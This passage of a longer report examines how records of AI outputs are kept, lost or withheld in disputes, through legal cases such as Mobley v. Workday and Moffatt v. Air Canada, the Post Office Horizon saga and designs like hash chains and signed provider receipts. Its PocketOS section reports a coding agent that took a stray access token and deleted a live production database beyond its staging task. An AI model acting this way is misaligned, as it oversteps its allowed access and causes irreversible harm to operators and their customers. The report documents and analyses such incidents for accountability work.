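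A US job candidate's lawyer would normally start by writing to the employer and the vendor to ask them to preserve their records. The letter gives both companies reason to expect a lawsuit, so they should stop deleting records. A model provider that isn't a likely defendant generally has no duty to preserve its records until it receives a subpoena. By day 45, a subpoena would usually arrive too late.

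### Suing the company behind a hiring tool

*Mobley v. Workday* is the best-known attempt to hold a hiring vendor responsible. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software and was rejected each time. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

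Workday argued that it only supplied software and that its customers made the decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the main claims to go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Mobley alleged that the software took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than only applying the employers' criteria. In May 2025, Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. She did not find in either ruling that Workday had discriminated.

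The agent theory makes the vendor a party to the case, with a party's duties to preserve and disclose evidence. A vendor's records can cover a very large number of decisions. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period. A court can also use a vendor's records to find out which employers were involved. In July 2025, Judge Lin ordered Workday to identify the customers that had switched on certain AI features.

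If the candidate in the hiring example were over 40 and living in the United States, they could use the same theory to seek the vendor's scores, prompts and version history. The employer should have some records too, because federal rules require private employers to keep job applications for one year and, once someone files a discrimination charge, to keep relevant records until the case ends. The theory probably doesn't extend to a model provider that sells general API access, because the provider doesn't screen applicants on an employer's behalf. The candidate would have to subpoena the provider's records.

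### Reasons for refusing credit, and whether they extend to jobs

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse-action notice that gives the specific main reasons or explains how to obtain them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) advised in 2022 that a lender can't omit the reasons because its algorithm is too complex to understand. In 2023 it added that a lender can't tick the closest reason on a sample form if it isn't the real one. It follows that using a vendor's model doesn't excuse a lender from giving the real reasons.

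It is uncertain how much weight this guidance still carries, since the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 and has become much less active. But the duty to give reasons comes from the Act and the regulation that implements it, so it doesn't depend on the guidance. A lender must send an accurate notice even if it can't get an explanation from its vendor, so it has a strong reason to demand the necessary records before it buys the tool.

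A rejected job applicant has no equivalent right under that law. The closest right is in the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires an employer to give an applicant a copy of a "consumer report" from an outside agency before rejecting them because of it. In January 2026, two job applicants sued the hiring-software company Eightfold, arguing that its assessments are consumer reports. If courts accept that argument, candidates would see the tool's report before the rejection, when the model provider would normally still have the text.

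## Cases in which the record was missing or out of reach

A right to a record helps only if some company still has the record and can make sense of it. Public cases show several ways this can fail. Axon, a police supplier, never stored the AI-generated text. Air Canada didn't produce its records, and the British Post Office had to request them from a supplier. Anthropic's privacy rules prevented its engineers from reading conversations. PocketOS, a small software company, knew exactly what an AI agent had done to its database but not why. Only the Axon, Anthropic and PocketOS cases certainly involved a language model.

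### Never stored: the first drafts of police reports

Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, sells police departments a tool called Draft One that writes the first draft of a police report. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024), the tool transcribes body camera audio and uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to turn the transcript into a first-person narrative. The officer edits the text, signs a statement that it is accurate, and files it. Axon is the application vendor, and the police department is the deployer.

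In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, used public records from police departments to investigate Draft One, Axon's tool for drafting police reports from recordings. It found that the records didn't show whether the officer or the model had written a given sentence. A defence lawyer would want to know this if, for example, a report stated that a suspect made a threatening gesture and the suspect denied it. The department had the recording and the final report, and Axon's log showed that the officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. Running the recording through the tool again would produce another draft, but nobody could check whether it matched the first.

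Axon chose this design deliberately. In a video about the product, an Axon manager said that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors, and that customers wouldn't have to worry about extra copies. A colleague compared the tool to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report. That comparison is fair for the officer's own edits but much weaker for the first draft, which the officer didn't write.

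Some departments couldn't list the reports that Draft One had helped to write. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that these reports were "not searchable". By contrast, the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 from a four-month period, because its officers had to name the tool at the end of each report. When the police in Frederick, Colorado, needed a list, Axon, the tool's vendor, exported one from its internal tracking.

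California responded with SB 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 October 2025. According to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*, it was the first state law to require officers to disclose their use of generative AI in a report. The law, archived by AGORA as *California SB 524*, also requires a department to keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, and to record who used the AI and which footage went into the report. These duties fall on the department, so neither Axon nor the company running the model has to keep anything. The law also provides that a draft is not the officer's statement, which should ease Axon's concern about disclosure because a lawyer can't treat the model's mistake as something the officer said.

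Axon then built a feature that stores original drafts. The *Draft One User Guide* (2026) dates it to December 2025. The feature is available only to American police and stays off until an administrator turns it on. A department can set the tool to delete each draft along with the recording it was based on. In California, deleting the draft this way would break the law if the department kept the report longer than the recording, and Axon advises against the setting in such cases.

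Even a stored draft might not show where the threatening gesture came from. Officers can dictate or type extra details before the tool writes anything, and Axon logs whether they did but doesn't store the notes themselves. If the gesture appears in the first draft, the model may have invented it or taken it from the officer's notes. A lawyer can now recover the draft and see what the officer changed afterwards, but if the officer added notes, nobody can rerun the tool with the same inputs.

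### Not produced: Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the customer had kept the evidence. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Another page on the website ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked two flights and applied for a partial refund, but didn't get it.

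Moffatt had taken a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. According to the decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the airline "did not provide any information about the nature of its chatbot". The decision doesn't mention a log of the conversation. The chatbot may not have used a language model. The conversation took place about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many customer-service chatbots picked from answers that staff had written in advance. If this one did, Air Canada could probably have explained the error easily by finding the faulty answer and whoever wrote it.

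The screenshot preserved at least the part of the output that mattered. An Air Canada representative accepted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words", so nobody had to prove that the screenshot was genuine. There is no sign that anyone tried to replay the exchange. The representative also told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. A replay after an update would have tested a different system.

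Moffatt won without an explanation of the chatbot's answer because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal had to decide whether the answer was misleading, whether the airline had taken reasonable care, and whether Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers and ordered it to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

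Rivers drew an adverse inference on only one point, the price of a bereavement fare, and none about the chatbot records. Air Canada was best placed to show what the fare would have been but provided no evidence, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 for each flight. A future tribunal could apply the same reasoning to a missing log. However, it could draw the inference only if a party failed to provide evidence "without sufficient explanation", and a company could argue that routine deletion after 30 days is a sufficient explanation.

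Screenshots also help only people who see the output. The rejected candidate in the hiring example never saw the score or the comment, so could not take a screenshot of either.

### Held by a supplier: the Post Office and Fujitsu

The Post Office scandal predates modern AI, but its division of records resembles that of an API deployment. Fujitsu supplied and ran Horizon, the accounting system in British post office branches. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office pursued the postmasters who ran the branches and prosecuted many of them. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 39 former postmasters (Court of Appeal, 2021). According to the Court of Appeal's *Richard Hawkes & Ors. v Post Office Limited*, a judge in an earlier civil case had found that concerns about Horizon's reliability were not adequately investigated, or were not fully and accurately disclosed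 to the people being prosecuted.

Fujitsu held the evidence of what Horizon had recorded. In *Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited*, submitted to the public inquiry, Patterson (2023) explains that the contract had required Fujitsu since 1999 to keep an audit trail of all transactions and events, secure against alteration and deletion. The Post Office obtained this data through an Audit Record Query (ARQ), a formal request to Fujitsu for a branch's records. A witness at the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026) confirmed the contractual limits of 720 ARQs and 250 for litigation in an email about these requests.

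In *Letter from BSFf to Inquiry relating to process of making ARQ request* (2024), the Post Office's lawyers, Burges Salmon and Fieldfisher, explain that the basic fee still covered 720 requests a year and that each further request cost £225. The Post Office usually exceeded this allowance. It could look up the most recent 12 months of records itself but needed Fujitsu for older disputes, and answers typically took two to six weeks. Fujitsu later refunded the extra charges for July 2020 to December 2023 because the requests had helped to resolve postmasters' queries.

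A fee of £225 is small next to the cost of a prosecution, so the limit can't excuse a failure to ask for the data, but it did give the Post Office a reason to ask less often. It is unclear how many requests the limit prevented.

Postmasters were in a worse position, because they depended on the Post Office to make the request. In autumn 2005, during its civil case against Lee Castleton, who had run the Marine Drive branch, the Post Office asked Fujitsu for the branch's data from January to March 2004. Fujitsu sent the files that November. Patterson says Fujitsu apparently did not know how much of the data the Post Office then passed on to Castleton. A rejected job candidate would depend on the employer in the same way if only the employer had a contract with the vendor.

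Nearly two decades later, the inquiry asked Fujitsu for the original files behind a spreadsheet from Castleton's case that covered 2 February 2004, but Fujitsu couldn't find them. In January 2004 it had extended its retention period from 18 months to seven years, and it stopped deleting audit data around June 2014, so its archive goes back only to about June 2007. A search turned up a CD of raw data from the branch, but the data started on 12 March. The spreadsheet's contents can still be recovered, but no one can check the spreadsheet by rebuilding it from the original files.

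The audit trail had other gaps even while Fujitsu was keeping it. In August 2000, backup tapes failed at both of its data centres, leaving six days of records incomplete. A courier then lost one of the tapes being sent for examination. Fujitsu used other archives to reduce the gap to one day. It has since found duplicate transactions and omissions caused by operators in data it supplied to the Post Office. Fujitsu identified about 2,400 data requests from November 2002 onwards, and Patterson states that it couldn't examine the reliability of the data supplied for each of them.

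Even a complete answer to an ARQ might not have explained a shortfall. Patterson "cannot confirm" that the data alone would have let a postmaster tell whether Horizon was working correctly. If a fault made Horizon record the wrong amount, an accurate copy of its records would contain the same error. The Post Office's first request about Marine Drive also asked for an analysis of helpdesk calls that might indicate faults. Such evidence, from outside the transaction log, could have been more useful to a postmaster than the transactions.

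Access remained difficult in 2024. In June, Fujitsu returned requests until the Post Office completed a new form, and ten were outstanding at one point, according to Post Office's *Email chain between Daniel Walton, Simon Oldnall and others* (2024). Fujitsu's *Audit Record Query (ARQ) Request Form* requires the Post Office to say whether the request relates to an investigation of, or action against, a postmaster. Fujitsu has good reason to ask this after so many wrongful convictions, but the form also shows how much influence a supplier gains over a dispute when it has the only copy of the evidence.

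### Shielded by privacy rules: Anthropic's faults of 2025

A company can have the relevant text on its own servers and still struggle to use it. In early August 2025, users began complaining that Claude's answers had become worse. They had their prompts and the answers, but couldn't see how Anthropic's servers had produced them. Anthropic controlled the servers and stored at least some of the conversations, but its rules limited when engineers could read them.

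Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and found three separate faults, which it described in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

| Fault | Start | What went wrong | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | From 4 September; still under way on Amazon Bedrock when Anthropic published its account |
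| Corrupted output | 25 August | Answers to English questions occasionally contained Thai or Chinese characters, and code contained obvious errors | 2 September |
| Faulty token selection | 25 or 26 August | The software sometimes dropped the most probable next token | 4 September for Haiku 3.5; 12 September for Opus 3 |

At first, about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made this much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent of requests. Some users had far more trouble than others because their follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. As a result, users' complaints contradicted each other and didn't point to a single cause.

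Anthropic's privacy controls restricted its engineers' access to the bad conversations, particularly those that users hadn't submitted as feedback, which made the faults harder to identify and reproduce. Anthropic admits that the delay also occurred because it relied too much on noisy tests, which missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Reading more conversations would probably have helped engineers most with the corrupted output, since a Thai word in the middle of an English answer is easy to spot. It would have helped less with the misrouted requests, because they would also have needed to know which server had answered.

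Replaying a prompt didn't reliably reproduce the token selection fault, because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it depended on factors such as which operations had run just before and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Claude Haiku 3.5. It couldn't reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

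Anthropic eventually explained most of the decline in quality, but not individual answers. Suppose the screening tool in the hiring example had used Sonnet 4 on 31 August and given a candidate an oddly low score. The vendor could have learned from the postmortem that up to 16 percent of requests in one hour had gone to the wrong servers, but it would still have needed Anthropic to confirm whether this candidate's request was one of them.

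Anthropic planned to build better debugging tools that preserve users' privacy, and asked people to keep sending feedback through its apps and its coding tool, Claude Code. Asking for feedback this way is sensible for people who use Anthropic's own products, but in an API deployment, the person who notices a bad answer usually complains to the vendor or the deployer, who would have to pass the example on to Anthropic.

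In a similar dispute in 2026, users complained about Claude Code for six weeks before Anthropic traced the problem to three changes in the product, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026). The changes affected different users at different times, but did not affect the API or the model's weights. Fortune (2026) reports that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's responses. The complaints about quality were justified. Anthropic could find the cause because it ran both the model and the software around it, but users had no way to tell which of the two was at fault.

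### Recorded but unexplained: the deletion of a production database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account. PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A fourth company, Railway, hosted the database.

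The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system that developers use for testing. It ran into a login credentials problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. To do so, it took an access token from an unrelated file and sent Railway a single command. The volume contained the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, and PocketOS's customers spent the next morning trying to serve people whose bookings had disappeared.

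The output was easy to recover in this case. Crane published the exact command. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, published by Railway, gives the same command and confirms that Railway's systems accepted the request as properly authenticated. Few disputes about AI have such clear evidence of what the system did.

Crane then asked the agent why it had done it. The agent answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession. Some of it can be checked, since the command did delete data and Crane considers the rules consistent with those that Cursor and PocketOS had set. The claim about guessing is much weaker evidence. The model wrote it in response to Crane's question, when it could already see that the deletion had gone wrong, and the claim would have sounded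 plausible whatever the actual cause.

The reasoning the model produced before the command would be better evidence, though Anthropic's customers can't read all of it. Neither Crane nor Railway reports that Anthropic or Cursor examined that reasoning, or that anyone tried replaying the task. As with the changed CVs in the hiring example, an investigator could run the task many times, with and without the token, against a harmless imitation of Railway's API. The results would show how likely the deletion was, but not what caused it on 24 April.

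The two companies also disagreed about whether the backups had survived, a question unrelated to the model. Crane wrote that the backups had been deleted with the volume and that the latest usable copy was three months old. According to Abdelwahab, Railway kept other backups offsite, and the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, in a post that Tom's Hardware (2026) reproduces. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from SF-based Cursor goes haywire, deletes database* that both companies confirmed the recovery. Crane had no access to Railway's records and so couldn't know that the data had survived.

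The token had the widest access available. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens gave access to everything and that customers couldn't restrict them. Railway replied that more limited tokens existed, but conceded that its design hadn't made the choice obvious.

Both accounts do explain why one command could do so much damage. The token was too powerful, Railway's API required no confirmation, and the deletion took effect at once. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay during which customers can undo a deletion made through the API, a fix that did not require knowing why the agent chose to delete the volume.

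### Why public cases are a poor sample

The PocketOS deletion seems to be the only well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which an API deployment produced a harmful output and none of the companies involved has publicly established why. Anthropic's failure to reproduce a suspected fault on Sonnet 4 comes close, but the fault is not known to have caused any particular harmful answer. The break-in at Hugging Face and the false tip to the Philadelphia police came from developers' own testing or internal use.

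The problem may be more common than a single case suggests. For a dispute to become public, someone usually has to notice the harm, suspect the AI system and have enough evidence to persuade a lawyer, a journalist or a tribunal. A missing record makes each of these less likely. Moffatt had a screenshot and Crane had the command, but someone without such evidence may give up after the company's first denial.

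A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose AI outputs harm 1,000 people in a year and the record is missing in 700 of those cases. If half of the 300 people with a record go public, but only 2 percent of the other 700 do, there would be 150 public cases with a record and 14 without. The record would then be missing in about 9 percent of public cases, compared with 70 percent of all cases.

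Access to records also depends on whether the organisation is public or private. EFF learned about Draft One by sending public records requests to dozens of police departments. Nobody can use public records laws to ask a private employer for the settings of its screening tool. The plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday* could point to more than 100 rejections, which most applicants can't do. Companies also have reasons to settle privately, and customers may not want to admit that they lost data.

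Publicity can also distort the sample in the other direction. An AI agent that deletes a company's database in nine seconds makes a good story, and Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days. A tool that gives older applicants slightly lower scores for a year is less dramatic and harder to notice. These cases therefore help identify ways that records fail, but they can't show which is most common.

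The table lists who could have prevented each failure. It concerns the record or the explanation, rather than the harm itself.

| Cause | Case | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Never stored | Draft One | Axon, by storing the first draft and the officer's notes; police departments, by requiring this when they bought the tool |
| Not produced | *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Air Canada, by saving the conversation and describing its chatbot to the tribunal |
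| Held by a supplier | Post Office and Fujitsu | The Post Office, by negotiating unlimited access or keeping its own copy; Fujitsu, by agreeing to this and keeping the original files for longer |
| Shielded by privacy rules | Anthropic's faults of 2025 | Anthropic, by giving customers a simple way to release a specific conversation to its engineers; customers, by using it |
| Recorded but unexplained | PocketOS | Nobody with certainty; Anthropic is best placed to investigate, if it still has the full reasoning and the model |

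## Ways to build a record that both sides can trust

Most of these failures had simple remedies, such as saving a draft or keeping a second copy. But a saved record settles a dispute only if the other side can trust it. In the hiring example, the vendor holds the best record and has an interest in what it shows. If the tool had written "probably close to retirement" about the candidate, the vendor could change the comment to "limited relevant experience" before anyone else saw the log. Customer-held storage, as in Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, wouldn't prevent this, because the vendor controls that storage.

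Several technical designs let each company keep its own records and let the others check that the records fit together and that nobody has altered them.

### Shared identifiers and common log fields

An investigator first has to match the entries. This is easiest if each company saves the others' identifiers, so that the vendor's entry for an application includes the employer's candidate number and the model provider's request ID. It also helps if the logs use the same names for the same things.

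OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises the data programs produce about their own operation. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out common field names for calls to AI models. It has separate fields for the model that the application requested and the model that answered, which would help an investigator notice when a general model name had started to refer to a newer snapshot. Other fields hold the response ID, the temperature, the seed and the token counts. The field for the provider's name is less reliable. Many companies' models work with software written for OpenAI's API, so the logging software records its best guess.

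By default, the log omits the system prompt, the input and the output, because they take up a lot of space and are often sensitive. The software records them only if a developer switches this on, so a vendor that kept the default settings would have only metadata on day 45. The log also omits the details of tool calls by default. If an agent deleted a database, the log might show which tool it used but not the command.

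For live systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately, under its own access rules, and putting a reference to it in the log. This would suit a hiring tool, but as of April 2026 the project hadn't documented a common format for these references.

The OpenTelemetry format is still a draft. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved it to a separate repository in June and had made no official release by 21 August. A vendor that keeps logs for years should therefore record which version of the format it used. The unfinished ISO logging standard may settle some of these choices.

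Some products already use shared identifiers within one company's systems. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, all events that follow from one user prompt share a "prompt.id", so a customer can reconstruct what Claude did in response. But an identifier can't show that a record is genuine, because anyone who can edit the log can also edit the identifier.

### How a hash chain exposes a later edit

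A hash function turns a text of any length into a short, fixed-length code called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a sound function, nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. The table shows three entries from the hiring tool, with made-up hashes shortened to four characters. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces hashes with 64.

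| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version 7 of the system prompt goes live | None | a41c |
| 2 | Score 41, "probably close to retirement" | a41c | 7be0 |
| 3 | Recruiter rejects the application | 7be0 | d935 |

Suppose the vendor rewrites the comment in entry 2. The hash of that entry is now 19f2, which doesn't match the 7be0 stored in entry 3. If the vendor changes entry 3 to match, the hash of entry 3 changes as well, from d935 to 5c08. In a longer log, the vendor would have to recalculate every later entry.

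A computer can do that in moments, so a chain that only the vendor holds gives weak protection. The protection is much stronger if the vendor sends the latest hash to the employer every evening. An employer that received d935 on day 1 can see on day 45 that the log now ends in 5c08, without having held the text. It would also notice if the vendor had deleted entry 3, even though the shorter chain would still be consistent.

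Ojewale and colleagues use a hash chain in their design for audit trails. They write that an auditor can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or shortened the log, but this is true only if the auditor can compare the log with a signature or a hash from outside it. They suggest both, including registering the log with an external timestamping service.

Their trail also records human decisions, listing each approval, and each waiver of a normal check, with a named owner, a reason and a scope. If the vendor rewrote its system prompt on day 20, the chain would show who had approved the change. Companies that don't want to share their logs can exchange signed pointers instead. A pointer gives an entry's location and number and a few harmless details, such as the model version, so an auditor can later confirm that two companies' records refer to the same event.

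Ojewale and colleagues built part of this as an open-source Python library. When an application calls a model, the library logs hashes of the request and response and the time taken, with an optional short preview of the text. They conclude that a trail can be added with little effort, but they report no measurements of speed or storage and haven't tested whether it helps auditors investigate. In one of their hypothetical cases, a hospital finds that patients' follow-up care was delayed after doctors used an AI tool to draft their notes. The trail would show which prompts were active and whether doctors had to review the drafts, but the hospital would still have to examine patients' charts.

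Hash chains can conflict with data protection law, because deleting a CV from the middle of a chain breaks it. The usual solution is to store the CV elsewhere and put only its hash in the chain. When the retention period ends, the vendor can then delete the CV without breaking the chain.

### A signed receipt from the model provider

A hash chain shows that the vendor hasn't changed its log since a certain day, but the vendor could have written something false in the first place. Ruling that out would require the model provider to confirm what its model returned.

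It could do so with a signed receipt. This is a proposal, not a service that vendors can buy from the main providers. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as it stood on 22 May, and that of AWS in less detail, and found that none of them issued a certificate for each output. The version below combines features of two published designs, Guan's *AEX* (2026) and *EigenAI* (2026). It would work as follows:

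1. The vendor generates two long random numbers, called salts, and sends them with the request.
2. The model answers. The provider calculates one hash from the request and the first salt, and another from the response and the second salt.
3. The provider puts both hashes in a short receipt with the request ID, the model snapshot, a code for its serving configuration and the time. It signs the receipt with a private key that only it holds.
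4. The vendor checks the signature with the provider's public key. It saves the receipt, the salts and the full text, and gives the employer a copy.
5. The provider deletes the text on its usual schedule, or immediately under zero data retention (ZDR).

The hashes are h₁ = SHA-256(s₁ ‖ request) and h₂ = SHA-256(s₂ ‖ response), where ‖ joins two pieces of data. The provider signs the list (request ID, h₁, h₂, snapshot, configuration, time).

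The secret random salts prevent anyone from guessing the text behind a hash. Without them, anyone who saw the hash of a score from 0 to 100 could hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matched. Using two salts also lets the vendor reveal the score to the candidate without making the prompt easier to guess. AEX salts only the request when an answer arrives in one piece, and Guan acknowledges that outsiders may be able to guess short outputs.

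Two programs can write the same request with different spacing, so AEX has both sides convert it to a standard form before hashing it. If an intermediary legitimately rewrites the request or the answer, it signs a receipt for its own change, which would be useful when a vendor buys a model through one. For answers that arrive in pieces, a hash chain across the pieces shows whether any are missing. A vendor can also mark the receipt as compulsory, in which case a provider that can't supply one should return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

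Guan tested a prototype on one computer, with a simulator in place of a real model. In 100 runs across five scenarios, every receipt passed, and the median checking time ranged from about 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds. A language model usually takes far longer to answer, so the delay should be unnoticeable. The test can't show how the system would perform with millions of customers.

### What the receipt would prove about the candidate

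Suppose the vendor has the receipt, the salts and the text on day 45. The table shows which disputes this would settle.

| Question | Answered by the receipt? |
|---|---|
| Did the model write this comment, or did the vendor change it? | Yes |
| Did the prompt contain the CV that the candidate submitted? | Yes, if the vendor reveals the prompt |
| Which snapshot did the provider say it used? | Yes |
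| Did that snapshot really produce the answer? | No |
| Did the vendor apply the right cut-off? | No, because this happened after the response |
| Did the vendor score the CV several times and keep one result? | No |
| Did the candidate's age lower the score? | No |

The receipt protects the vendor if the provider denies that its model wrote the comment. It also protects the provider, which could show that an altered comment doesn't match the signed hash, even though the provider no longer has the text. But if the vendor loses the text, nobody can recover it from the hash. The receipt would then prove only that a call took place, which could still matter if the vendor claimed the tool had never processed the application.

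A vendor could also show one receipt and hide two others. The provider could make this harder by numbering the receipts in each workspace, so that a gap in the numbers would reveal a withheld receipt. The vendor's bill could serve as another check. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) describes TokenProv, a system in which providers sign records of token use so that customers can audit their charges. If the provider billed the vendor for three calls about one application, the vendor would have to explain why it had produced only one receipt. TokenProv's designers intended it for billing disputes and tested it on small open models, so this use would extend their idea. Neither check would reveal a call that the vendor made through a different account or another provider.

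The receipt can't explain the score either, but it would make the later tests more reliable. An expert who scores the CV again with a different graduation year would know they were using the original prompt. If the configuration code had changed since day 1, the expert would know to treat the results with more caution.

According to Ansari, Anthropic and Google already sign one part of the record, the blocks of their models' reasoning. Anthropic's signatures work across its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. When an application sends a block back, the provider can check that its model produced it. The signatures are meant for the provider's own use and don't give outsiders independent proof of where the text came from, but they show that signing at this scale is practical.

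Ansari rates this kind of signing as deployable now. A second reviewer rated seven of the survey's 20 mechanisms, chosen at random, and gave the same rating as Ansari on five. The reviewer's rating of this one was one step more cautious.

### Proving which model ran

A provider could sign a receipt that names the wrong snapshot, whether deliberately or by mistake. The statistical tests described earlier can't show whether the receipt for a single answer is correct. Stronger methods try to tie the individual answer to the model that produced it.

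One way to build a trustworthy record is to make the calculation exactly repeatable. In *EigenAI*, the request specifies the software package, the type of graphics processor, the driver, the sampling rule and the seed, and it can include a hash that covers any documents used in the prompt. Running the same request again in the same environment produces an identical output, which ordinary replays may not, so someone with access to the model can check the original by repeating it. Making the calculation repeatable can slow the service, as it did in Thinking Machines Lab's test. For a closed model, only the provider or someone it trusts could repeat the run.

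Another approach uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer whose hardware can sign a statement identifying the code running inside it. Nvidia documents this feature for its H100 and B200 chips, and Google Cloud sells general-purpose computing of this kind. Ansari found that none of the four companies offered it through their model APIs, which he attributes to product decisions rather than missing technology. He thinks a regulator could require it within two or three years.

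A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the hardware. It proves mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model's weights. Researchers have produced such proofs for small models, but Ansari writes that for the largest models the extra time and computing power are orders of magnitude too high to be commercially viable. He expects practical use in roughly five to ten years.

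*FlashProve-Next* (2026) tries to avoid that burden by accepting a less exact proof. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. For each answer, it proves that it holds a record of a calculation that fits the commitment and produces that answer. The proof also covers the hidden reasoning, and anyone can check the proof on an ordinary processor. The provider doesn't have to reveal the weights, the number of layers or the general type of model.

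The proof allows a small share of the calculation and of the tokens to break the rules. This tolerance matters when a decision depends on a single token. If the limit were 1 percent, for example, about 11 tokens in a 1,186-token output could break the sampling rule without causing the proof to fail, and changing one of them could turn a 71 into a 41. The method therefore seems better at catching a provider that substitutes a cheaper model than at certifying every word of one comment.

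### Agents that act across several companies

Records are harder to join when AI agents pass work to each other. Suppose the screening tool uses another company's agent to check a candidate's professional licence. That agent passes the search to a third company's agent, which finds someone else with the same name and reports that the licence has expired. The vendor's log shows only the wrong answer.

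A trace identifier passed along with the task would let an investigator find the matching entries at all three companies. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can already pass one to the commands it runs, so that their log entries appear under the agent's own. But the link can break easily, because interactive Claude Code sessions ignore identifiers from outside, and other companies' software may do the same.

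The investigator also needs to know which agent acted. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, describe three existing ways to identify agents:

- An Agent Card, part of a protocol that Google published in 2025, is a file in which an agent lists its abilities and how other agents should authenticate themselves.
- A decentralised identifier lets an agent prove who it is without a central registry.
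- SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running software, gives each program an identity that others can verify cryptographically.

An Agent Card helps one agent find another but doesn't prove who sent a particular request. The other two could support such proof, but only if the companies also record each handover. Kurtz and Krawiecka write that tasks passed between agents under Google's protocol lack cryptographically verifiable accountability. They describe a model, ARIA, that would record each delegation separately and verifiably. In the licence check, the vendor's request and the request to the third company would each have their own record.

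Even a verified identity can mislead an investigator. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a valid token it had found in an unrelated file, so Railway's systems authenticated the request. If an agent can use another program's credentials, a record with a valid signature may identify the wrong program.

Ojewale and colleagues would also log the response to an incident, including when someone noticed the problem, who assessed it, what evidence they consulted and what they decided. These entries would have helped with the false tip to the Philadelphia police, where the main open questions were about the two months before Anthropic noticed. The US agencies' voluntary guidance also recommends tamper-resistant logs, which a hash chain could provide. Anyone reading a log of what an agent did would still need the agent's permissions and instructions to understand much from it.

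### Cost, secrecy and the danger of keeping more

Storage costs very little. The two hashes and the signature in AEX take 128 bytes. Even if a complete receipt needs a kilobyte, 100,000 applications a year produce only about 100 megabytes. The larger expense is changing software, protecting the signing keys and keeping old public keys available. A California employer that keeps records for four years would need to check signatures from the first year, and the signature method would have to remain secure for that long.

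A stronger objection for providers may be that every receipt is potential evidence against them. A signed statement that a particular snapshot produced "probably close to retirement" would be hard to disown in court. The same signature would protect the provider from a vendor that blamed it for a comment the model never produced, but a provider whose contract already shifts most of the risk to its customers may not think that protection worth the trouble. Large customers could probably change that by asking for receipts in their contracts.

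Trade secrets are easier to protect, because the configuration code doesn't have to describe the configuration. If the code is the same on day 1 and day 45, the provider is reporting no change, and if it differs, the vendor can ask why. The vendor can similarly protect its system prompt by hashing it separately from the CV. It could then show the candidate that the tool had read the right CV and reveal the system prompt only to a court. Guan points out that receipts may still reveal which intermediaries handled a request and whether one of them altered the answer.

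The privacy objection is harder to answer because the receipt isn't much use unless someone keeps the text. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging metadata instead of raw text where possible, removing sensitive details, and recording every inspection of a log. Keeping less text is sensible for most purposes, but the candidate's complaint may depend on the exact words of the comment.

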